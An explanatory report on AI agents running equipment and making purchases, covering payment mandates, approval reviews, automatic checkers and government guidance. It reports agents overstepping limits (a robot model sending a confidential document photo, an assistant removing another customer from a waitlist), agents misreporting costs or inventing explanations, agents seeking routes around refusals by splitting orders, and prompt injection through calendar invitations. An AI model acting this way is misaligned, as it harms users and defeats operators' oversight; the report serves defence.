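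Saving energy while improving comfort is harder than saving energy alone, which only requires switching off the heating. But the size of the saving depends on what the model replaced. Any competent controller could save a lot of energy in an office that cools empty rooms all day, but much less in one that already uses model predictive control, a conventional method that calculates how the building will respond before choosing the settings. Results from one office over seven and a half weeks are also weak evidence of how the model would perform in other buildings and seasons.

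*ThermoLLM* concludes from this trial and one other study that control by language models is "already highly feasible". Neubauer and colleagues are more cautious. They classify 63 of the 66 studies as suitable only for research, three as nearly ready for industry to adopt, and none as ready. The office trial is among the three because it took place in a real building and limited the model's decisions to comfort settings.

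Slow responses still limit what a language model can control in a building. Agents in the reviewed studies took seconds to minutes to respond, while some heating and cooling equipment needs a decision within one to a few seconds. The model can choose a room's target temperature, but a conventional controller has to operate the valves and fans.

No study in the review let a model make safety-critical decisions, such as shutting down a boiler in an emergency, without human oversight. Neubauer and colleagues say such a role would require programs that block forbidden commands, a fixed controller that can take over, and independent sensors. None of the current prototypes had these protections.

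Models that only advise technicians avoid some of these dangers, but their advice can also be unreliable. In one study in the review, extra training raised a model's accuracy at identifying faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The model needed separate training for other types of equipment, such as chillers. It could also name the right fault but explain its cause unreliably, which might lead a technician to replace the wrong part.

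### A season of simulated wheat

*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) tested whether agents could manage a crop for 241 simulated days. Four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna divided each day's work. One summarised the weather, soil and crop data, one chose whether to water or fertilize, one checked the amount, and one reviewed the effect of the previous action. An ordinary program then rejected any invalid command. A single action could apply at most 8 kg of one fertilizer per hectare, or 2 cm of water, which limited the damage from any one mistake.

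The researchers compared these agents with a program trained by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. The program had trained for about a million simulated steps under one set of conditions, based on South Dakota's weather in 2000. They then tested both systems under those conditions and again with a different location, soil and weather year.

| Result per hectare | Language-model agents | Trained program |
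| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield, familiar conditions | 4,152 kg | 5,976 kg |
| Nitrogen, familiar conditions | 68 kg | 554 kg |
| Irrigation, familiar conditions | 21 cm | 141 cm |
| Yield, new conditions | 6,519 kg | 110 kg |
| Nitrogen, new conditions | 98 kg | 632 kg |
| Irrigation, new conditions | 28.5 cm | 113 cm |

Kaushik and colleagues call the agents' result under familiar conditions competitive, though the agents grew 1.8 tonnes (31%) less wheat than the trained program. The agents could still have been the better choice for a farmer, since they used nearly half a tonne less nitrogen and 1.2 metres less water.

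Under the new conditions, the trained program's crop almost failed completely. This shows the advantage of a system that can reason about an unfamiliar field, but the trained program was a weak baseline. Its training took less than three hours on a personal computer and covered only one location and one year of weather. A program trained on many fields and many years of weather would have been a fairer comparison.

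The simulator also supplied the soil measurements directly, whereas sensors in a real field drift and break. Kaushik and colleagues plan to test the agents on real plants next.

### Hazards and hijacked devices

Butter-Bench and Berman's tests score whether a robot completes its task, so charging at a glass door and standing still count equally as failures. The dangerous incidents in these studies therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often models foresee a hazard or refuse a dangerous command.

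Sharrock and colleagues tested how a model responds to pressure that only a machine can face. They made the robot's battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, possibly without recognizing that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed where the laptop was.

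The researchers got the idea when the charging dock failed during early development, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot. The model wrote pages of melodramatic text about its failure to recharge, similar to the "meltdown" loops in the first Vending-Bench. They could not reproduce this behavior with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt to dock.

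Outsiders can also misuse equipment by planting text for an agent to read. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in the user's home. The attack began when the user asked the assistant about upcoming meetings. The user's settings determined whether the invitation was added to the calendar automatically.

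Prompt injection, which can make a shopping agent buy the wrong product, can also be used against agents that control physical equipment. The attacks the researchers considered included unlocking doors and opening windows so that somebody could break in. Larger buildings may be exposed too. Neubauer and colleagues found that few designs check where manuals and work orders come from before a model reads them.

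### Long unattended operation

In Drone-Bench, a newer test from Anthropic and Andon Labs, a model must fly a drone to find and follow a target. Most of the tests described here were short. Butter-Bench limited a whole delivery to 15 minutes, and Project Fetch lasted a day. The office trial is the longest of the tests on real equipment, since the wheat agents' 241 days were simulated.

Even if the model in the office had caused no serious failures, seven and a half weeks would be too short to rule out rare ones. If such failures occur at random at a steady rate, a system that failed once every two and a half weeks on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting through the trial without one. To rule out a rate of one failure a year with the same confidence, an operator would need about three years without a failure. Changing the model or the equipment during those years would weaken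 the evidence.

Long operation also brings problems that don't show up in a short test, such as a thermometer that reads slightly higher each month. An agent can notice this only by comparing today's readings with much older ones. When Berman and colleagues removed most of the earlier history from models controlling a robot arm, only Claude Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. The other models had apparently relied mainly on their most recent steps, which is enough to move a plate but not to detect a slow fault.

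In Project Fetch and in Berman's trials, people were there to stop the robots when they became dangerous. An operator who leaves such equipment unattended overnight would need another way to stop it.

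## How do payment systems record and limit an agent's authority?

A card payment shows that somebody used valid card details, but not what the buyer asked an agent to buy. Newer payment systems keep a signed record of the buyer's instructions, let ordinary programs enforce limits, or ask the buyer to approve each purchase. These methods can stop an agent from spending too much or paying the wrong seller, but signed limits don't prevent it from choosing badly within them. A shop can also turn away an agent that one of its customers has authorised.

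### What a card payment leaves out

Tapping a card in a shop is a clear sign of intent because the buyer has usually just seen the goods and the price. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* points out that this sign disappears when an agent acts on instructions given hours or days earlier. The bank receives only the card number, the amount and the merchant's name, so it can't tell whether the agent bought a bicycle helmet or a toy helmet at the same price from the same shop.

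Merchants also lose information when an agent places an order. Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, notes that fraud-detection software assesses buyers partly by their typing, device and location, which it can't detect in these orders. The order could include other details, such as the agent's identity and the buyer's conditions, but current fraud software isn't set up to use them.

Google's AP2 divides the problem into three questions: whether the user authorized the agent to make the particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if the transaction is wrong.

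### How AP2's mandates work

More than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version had three mandates, for the buyer's intent, the basket and the payment. Version 0.2, which Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates to April 2026, has two, a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for what it may pay. Each has an open form, which sets conditions, and a closed form, which names one purchase.

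Suppose a buyer asks for running shoes, size 43, under $120, by Friday, and then goes to work. Under the specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent turns the request into fields. It may have to ask for missing details, such as a colour.
2. The buyer reads the fields and signs the open mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
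3. The agent finds a pair, and the merchant sends it a signed description of the basket.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of this description. A hash is a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anybody altered the basket.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the closed Payment Mandate against the buyer's conditions and releases a payment credential.
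6. The merchant checks the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the credential covers this basket. Both return signed receipts.

A buyer who stays at the screen signs the closed mandates directly, without any open ones.

All the checks have to run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a language model for other work, because a seller's text may influence the shopping agent but can't change how a program compares two numbers.

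The agent must also show each company only the conditions that company needs to check. The price limit can be placed in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, so a merchant selling shoes for $95 doesn't have to learn that the buyer would have paid almost $120. The credential provider can check the payment from a hash of the basket, without seeing what the buyer bought.

### Three ways the shoe order can go wrong

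The open mandates for the shoes might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Mandate | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Running shoes | Checkout | Merchant |
| Size | EU 43 | Checkout | Merchant |
| Promised delivery | Friday or earlier | Checkout | Merchant |
| Total, including postage | Under $120 | Payment | Credential provider |
| Permitted payees | Three named shops | Payment | Credential provider |
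| Agent's public key | The buyer's own agent | Both | Everyone who receives the mandate |
| Expiry | Wednesday, 6 p.m. | Both | Everyone who receives the mandate |

AP2 requires the key and recommends the shortest workable expiry. The other fields are examples. *Agents of Commerce*, which describes the earlier version of AP2, uses a similar shoe order, in which the agent asks the buyer for a size, a colour and a maximum price.

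If the agent chooses a $140 pair, the credential provider compares the total with the limit and refuses to release the credential. It can do this only if the mandate contains a price limit. A dishonest merchant might instead show a $115 basket and try to charge $140. The payment processor should stop this charge, because the credential covers only the $115 basket.

Suppose the agent orders size 42. If the mandate has a size field set to 43, the merchant's program must reject the order. If the mandate specifies only "running shoes" and a price, the order passes every check. AP2 requires anyone who adds a new type of condition, such as size, to define its format and the exact procedure for checking it. A shop that lists only American sizes would need an agreed conversion table, or its program might reject shoes that fit. A mandate can't prevent a merchant from accepting an order for size 43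 and then shipping size 42, but the signed basket shows that the merchant made the mistake.

In the last case, the shoes are size 43, cost $89 and arrive on Thursday, but the buyer finds them ugly. Every check passes, including those on the signatures. The buyer could have specified a colour, but then the agent might have missed a dark grey pair for $60 that the buyer would have loved. Extra fields can rule out only the mistakes that the buyer foresees. A legal article on Mondaq gives the example of a flight booking that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags.

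Some conditions can require the buyer's approval instead of blocking a purchase outright. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A condition like this would protect the buyer of the ugly shoes without anyone having to define "ugly", since the buyer could at least return them.

### OpenAI's checkout and wallet

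OpenAI and the payment company Stripe took a simpler approach in September 2025 with their Agentic Commerce Protocol. It powered Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. According to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*, buyers tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. ChatGPT then passed the order to the merchant, which accepted or declined it and took the payment through its usual processor.

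The buyer's permission was attached to a payment token, which replaced the card details and worked only for a specific amount and merchant. Such a token would prevent a merchant from charging $140 for a $115 order, but the buyer would still have to notice if the order was for the wrong size before confirming it.

OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout in March 2026 to focus on helping people find and compare products. It returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet, according to News' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026). OpenAI developed the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and it works through OpenAI's "dots" agents.

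CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) describes an agent that shows the buyer the merchant, items, total and card before each purchase. The buyer approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real ones. Approval doesn't guarantee that the order went through, so the buyer still needs the merchant's confirmation.

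This approval step lets the buyer reject the ugly shoes, which AP2's advance conditions can't do, but the buyer has to look at every basket. Wagman calls an agent that needs approval for every purchase "a faster checkout button, not an agent". OpenAI expects to relax the requirement eventually. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, users would set spending limits, product categories or time periods in advance, and the agent would buy within them. The wallet would then have the same problem as AP2 in translating what the buyer wants into fields.

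At launch, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with eligible American cards could use the wallet. The Paypers reports that OpenAI warned merchants that their websites or fraud systems might block legitimate purchases.

### What the card networks require

Visa's 2026 rules put most of the duties on the company that provides the agent. According to Mondaq's summary, the provider must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, and enforce controls that match what the user delegated. It must also keep records of the authorisation and the details of each transaction.

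For the shoe order, the provider would have to be able to show that this buyer gave the instruction, that its system enforced the $120 limit, and what the system bought. Following the rules probably protects the provider from Visa's fines, but Mondaq notes that a customer could still claim the agent exceeded its authority. The provider would also hold much of the evidence for a dispute in which it might be at fault.

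Mastercard and Google have developed a signed record that other companies can check. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes an open specification that should work with different agents, wallets and payment networks. The record combines the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for passwordless login. The consumer must complete a biometric step before the agent can buy anything.

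Verifiable Intent builds this record from three linked signatures. The card issuer vouches for the cardholder, the cardholder signs the instructions and limits, and the agent signs the purchase. Programs can check each link and compare the purchase with the limits. Like AP2, the design shows each party only the data it needs. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that merchants can see enough to decide whether to ask for further confirmation when the consumer is absent.

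Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists the specification as draft version 0.1. Fintech News Singapore reported that Mastercard planned to build the specification into Agent Pay, its service for agent purchases. Greenwood is mainly concerned about adoption, because a purchase made outside the scheme gives the merchant no shared record.

### Paying in stablecoins

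Agents using Coinbase's x402 protocol usually pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, typically one dollar. A website responds to an agent's request with a price and a wallet address. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the signed transfer attached. The website checks the transfer, directly or through another company, and then supplies what the agent asked for.

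The merchant sees a valid payment from a wallet, but the payment doesn't show who owns the wallet or what the owner told the agent to buy. To limit spending, the owner has to set a cap in the wallet's software or put only a small amount of money in the wallet. AP2 can supply the missing record, and its documentation includes a guide to using the two protocols together.

### Taking authority back

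Suppose the buyer finds a pair of shoes in a shop on Tuesday and no longer wants the agent to order any. With ChatGPT Wallet, the buyer can decline the next request. AP2's core specification relies on mandates expiring and describes no step for cancelling one early, so the agent's authority would last until Wednesday evening unless the wallet or agent provider offered its own way to stop it.

An agent could also use an open mandate to buy two pairs. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but it relies on the agent to comply, even though it elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. If two shops received the same mandate, both would find it valid. A credential provider that handled both payments would be better placed to notice the reuse.

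The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can withdraw an agent's authority by moving the money to a new wallet. A cardholder can ask the bank to block the card, but this also stops all other payments made with it. For standing permissions, Mondaq recommends that providers let users easily narrow or withdraw an agent's authority, and that any change take effect before the next transaction.

### How shops recognise agents

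A shop that wants to accept agents has to distinguish them from programs that copy prices or test stolen cards. OpenAI advises merchants to use Web Bot Auth, in which an agent's provider signs the agent's web requests. The shop's firewall checks the signature against the provider's public key and can let the agent in if the signature is valid.

This signature shows whose agent is visiting, and a mandate shows what the buyer has authorised, but neither shows that the shop has agreed to deal with agents. The shop can use the signature to refuse them, so a provider that expects a refusal has a reason to disguise its agent as an ordinary customer.

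In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who had sent Muse to shop there saw a message that unauthorised agents violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant could use passwords and payment methods without seeing them.

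Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon has sued, argues that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

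### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon accused Perplexity of entering customers' accounts covertly and ignoring requests to stop. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let Facebook shut out another company even though users had given that company their passwords. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon's site.

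The Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on 4 August. To win under the hacking law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without permission, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). When a user gives the assistant a task, it sends screenshots of the browser window from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. The judges concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

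The August ruling gives shopping agents limited protection. It concerned a temporary ban, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the judges decided only on the facts presented. If an agent logs in from its provider's own servers, the access might count as the provider's. The decision also did not require Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon now relies on its contract with customers. If an agent's access counts as the user's, the user may be breaking the site's conditions by sending it.

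Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, a federal judge in California narrowed the suit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The judge has not decided whether those claims are true, so it remains unsettled how far a shop can use the courts to keep out an agent its customers have authorised.

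### What a signature can settle

*Agents of Commerce* describes AP2's mandates as a record that shows a payment processor which party is accountable. This is about right for the $140 charge, because an investigator can recalculate the hash of the basket, match the receipts to the mandates and find out whose check failed. However, AP2 doesn't cover the rest of the dispute process, and its records can't settle what a merchant has to prove. Greenwood notes that it is still undecided whether a merchant must prove that it delivered what it advertised, or that the consumer consented to the agent's purchase.

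The record can also be wrong from the start, because the shopping agent drafts the mandate. If the buyer asks for size 43, the agent writes 42, and the buyer signs without reading, every later check will enforce the wrong size. The signed mandate will also be evidence that the buyer asked for 42. Keeping the buyer's original message with the mandate's fields would expose the mistake.

AP2 also lets merchants and payment companies rely on a list of trusted agent providers, so some mandates may not carry the buyer's own signature. Such a mandate shows what the provider recorded, which is weaker evidence if the buyer and the provider disagree about the instruction.

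Even an accurate mandate proves only that the agent had authority, not that it used good judgement. Verifiable Intent's specification states this limit, according to *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer* (Pico, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells a product meant to fill the gap. Wagman adds that a signature can't show whether the agent understood the buyer's preferences, acted in the buyer's interest or was free of outside incentives.

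Those incentives are already plausible. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on Instant Checkout sales. OpenAI said the service did not influence product results, but when several merchants sold the same product, whether they had enabled Instant Checkout was a factor in how ChatGPT ranked them. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases for now. If it later charges merchants a commission, the mandate for an $89 pair of shoes won't show whether the agent chose them to suit the buyer or to earn the commission.

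## What can an operator do to limit the damage?

An operator can cheaply cap its losses by putting an ordinary program between the agent and the money, or a simple circuit between the agent and the machine, to enforce limits. These limits stop large errors but not smaller ones, such as buying the wrong goods at a normal price. Operators often rely on people to catch the rest by approving each action, but in a 2026 experiment on software work, reviewers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous actions.

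### What each control catches

| Control | An error it catches | An error it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | The agent repeats an order all night | The agent buys the wrong size |
| Approved suppliers | A forged invoice redirects a payment to a stranger | An approved supplier overcharges |
| Approval above a threshold | One large order for unsuitable goods | Many small wrong orders |
| Delayed execution | A duplicate order that somebody spots within hours | An error that nobody looks for |
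| Second check | An order that nobody asked for | A false fact that both checks accept |
| Interlock | A setting that would thaw a freezer | A safe setting that wastes electricity |
| Stop control | A continuing fault that somebody has noticed | Payments that have already gone out |
| Complete log | A pattern of errors, after the event | The first error, while it is happening |

A budget limits an agent's spending only if the program that has the payment details enforces it. The agent must also be unable to raise the limit or add names to the list of approved suppliers.

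The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical firm that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. The firm reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs and checking its authority at every request.

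Spending limits need to cover short periods as well as long ones. If a fault makes an agent repeat a $500 order every minute overnight, a monthly budget of $10,000 stops it after at most 20 orders, and a daily limit of $1,000 stops it after two. Approval thresholds also need to apply to running totals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An agent that needs approval for one $500 order might place 25 orders of $20 instead, unless the threshold applies to everything it buys from a supplier in a week.

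Spending limits also do not prevent harm that costs the operator nothing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. A tool that let the assistant change only its own user's bookings would have prevented this removal.

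### What a review is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm's agent places 190 orders a month at $20 each and ten at $500 each. The firm spends $3,800 on the small orders and $5,000 on the large ones. If 2% of each kind are wrong, and a wrong order wastes its whole price, the expected waste is 2% of $8,800, or $176 a month.

If a person reviews only the ten large orders and catches 80% of the errors in them, the expected waste on those orders falls from $100 to $20. The expected waste on the small orders is still $76, so the total is $96. If the person reviews all 200 orders and still catches 80% of the errors, the total falls to about $35.

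The first ten reviews save $80 a month, or $8 each. The other 190 save about $61, or 32 cents each. At a wage of $20 an hour, 32 cents pays for less than a minute of the reviewer's time, so checking every small order is worthwhile only if each check is very quick. Quick checks are more likely to miss errors. If reviewing everything lowers the share of errors caught below about 45%, the firm wastes more than if it carefully reviewed only the large orders.

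Monthly losses vary widely around the averages. In about four months out of five, none of the ten large orders is wrong, so the operator can learn little from a month without such errors about whether its reviews work.

Price is also only a rough guide to which orders need approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, and for unusual behavior by an agent. Users could also set their own purchase thresholds. A café with no stove would review an order for 120 eggs because it is unusual, even if the eggs were cheap.

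### Do people read what they approve?

Research on people's attention to permission requests predates agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 finding that few users attended to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, and a 2010 finding that people habitually accept consent forms that look like familiar boilerplate. Researchers also describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, especially after it has worked reliably for a while.

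The most detailed data on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An early company report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, found that users accept 93% of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the share had reached 97% by August 2026. Neither figure proves that people approve without reading, since most requests are probably harmless. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of the orders in the invented example above.

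To measure how attentive reviewers are, someone has to plant errors and count how many they catch. Anthropic had a research firm do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

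If reviewers in the invented example caught 13.6% of errors, checking all 200 orders would still leave $152 of waste. Employees might catch more than the testers did, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas an employee who approves a bad $500 order may have to explain it. Fatigue might also matter less, since 200 orders a month is only about ten per working day. A wrong price may be easier to spot than a dangerous command, although a wrong size may not be. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check as a replacement for approval requests.

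Other studies also find that human approval often fails to stop harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed the command but not its effect on the files.

Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set rules that allowed some kinds of action, blocked others and sent the rest to them for a decision. Under these rules, 148 actions that exceeded the agent's task still went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

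Some users stop reviewing individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. This may reflect justified trust as well as fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives pressure to finish work as another reason users repeatedly approve actions.

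### Requests that people can judge

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. This gap suggests that an operator might get better reviews by asking a manager to approve one weekly purchasing plan instead of 50 orders, although plans may just give people more to disagree with. A program would then have to check each order against the plan, because an agent can deviate from what the manager approved.

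The content of an approval request matters too. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line. The equivalent for a purchase would be "Pay $480 to Nordic Supplies?", which omits the size, the quantity and the returns policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain summary, the agent's reason for acting and a colour that shows how easily somebody could undo the action. The agent should wait if nobody answers.

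*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving reviewers between tasks, deliberately slowing some approvals and flagging approvals that look careless. An operator can test whether these measures work by planting a few wrong orders each month, as Anthropic's study did with commands, and blocking them before they reach the supplier.

### A second check with different weaknesses

An automatic check doesn't get tired, but it can miss the same errors as the agent, as the "chief executive" in Project Vend did. Anthropic's auto mode reduces this danger by limiting what the checking model reads to the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. The checker doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted commands. When Anthropic tried including this material, the checker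 performed worse.

In a shop, such a checker would read the manager's instruction to restock the drinks and the proposed order, but not the customer's plea or the forged board minutes that led to it. The checker would flag an order for a PlayStation, but it might approve one for cola at $4 a can, because it couldn't tell whether the agent had found that price or made it up. An ordinary program that looks up the price, like the compulsory checks in Project Vend, is better suited to catching that error.

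In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's checker correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A purchasing agent's checker could make the same mistake if it treated "sort out the drinks" as permission to sign a year-long contract. Anthropic's checker also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff.

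In the experiment, requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. The commands that were hard for the program to judge were apparently hard for people too, so the two checks were less independent than one might expect. Anthropic still warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

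When the agent is blocked, it receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops until a person steps in. A shop could use a similar rule for refused payments, since repeated refusals may mean that somebody is manipulating the agent.

### Delaying, blocking and stopping

An operator can also hold orders for a few hours before sending them. At the Stockholm café, this would have let a program combine the ten orders that Mona sent to one supplier within 48 hours, but it could have made Mona miss even more of its wholesaler's deadlines. If nobody responds, a delayed order still goes out, whereas an order awaiting approval doesn't. Delays therefore suit cheap, routine orders, for which a missed delivery may cost more than an occasional mistake.

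A machine's interlock needs its own sensor. If the cold store's safety circuit uses the same thermometer as the agent, both will act on a false reading of −20 °C. An operator who limits each action also needs to limit the total. The simulated wheat agents could apply at most 8 kg of a fertilizer per hectare at a time, but the maximum dose on each of the 241 days would have added up to 1,928 kg per hectare.

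A stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. For a purchasing agent, it has to cancel the agent's access to payments, clear any pending orders and halt any other agents working on its behalf. Closing the conversation is not enough, because those orders could still go through and the other agents could keep working.

Stopping an agent that runs equipment can be dangerous. If the warehouse agent has set the freezer to 18 °C, switching off the agent leaves that setting in place. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, a standard for Australian government bodies, calls for shutdown controls that also restore the last known safe state. In the warehouse, such a control would return the thermostat to −22 °C as the agent stops.

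### Reconstructing a bad order

Suppose a café manager asks for 40 glasses and 400 arrive, because the supplier sells them in cases of ten. To find out what happened, an investigator needs these records:

| Record | What it shows in this case |
| --- | --- |
| The manager's original message | She asked for 40 glasses |
| The supplier's page as the agent received it | The price was for a case of ten |
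| The agent's notes and earlier messages | They don't mention the case size |
| The exact order and the supplier's reply | The agent entered a quantity of 40, and the supplier confirmed 40 cases |
| The model, instructions and tools in use | The operator had changed none of them that month |
| The limits in force and the result of each check | The total exceeded the threshold, so the program asked for approval |
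| The approval screen, the approver and the time taken | The screen showed "glasses × 40", and the manager approved it in two seconds |

The agent misread the page, the approval screen hid the mistake, and the supplier delivered what the order specified. Without a saved copy of the page, the investigator couldn't rule out that the supplier had changed it afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent may act differently even when its instructions appear identical, so rerunning the agent can't replace these records.

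The agent must not be able to edit its own log, and the agencies want a person to review any request to delete records. The log should also name the person or tool whose request led to each action. In the agencies' example of the purchasing agent, the attacker's payments looked legitimate because the records showed only that a trusted agent had made them. Full logs can be too long to search, so IMDA suggests prioritizing high-risk activities such as financial transactions.

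Asking the agent why it ordered 400 glasses is an unreliable way to find out. The model generates its answer from whatever is in its context window, and that answer may not describe the process that produced the order. One of Andon Labs' agents explained its purchases by describing a program that didn't exist, and OpenAI's Operator misreported the cost of Fowler's groceries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend checking agents' reports against system logs.

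Reasoning that a model wrote before it acted is more useful, since it can show what the model had noticed. In one case, it showed that an agent knew it had no safety document when it claimed to have emailed one. But the reasoning may leave out things that influenced a purchase. A better test is to run copies of the agent many times with and without a suspected cause, such as one line on the supplier's page, and compare what they buy.

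### What governments advise

Singapore launched IMDA's framework in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update on 20 May added case studies and advice on automation bias and on agents supplied by other firms. The original text is guidance, consisting mostly of steps that organisations "should consider".

IMDA advises firms to give each agent only the tools and data it needs, make it follow set procedures where possible, and make sure they can take it offline. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, so an employee who can spend up to $200 shouldn't be able to authorise an agent to spend $2,000.

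The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that humans are ultimately accountable. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises firms to divide duties among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users, and to set outside suppliers' obligations by contract. It also accepts that people can't continuously monitor everything agents do, and recommends training reviewers and regularly auditing whether their oversight works.

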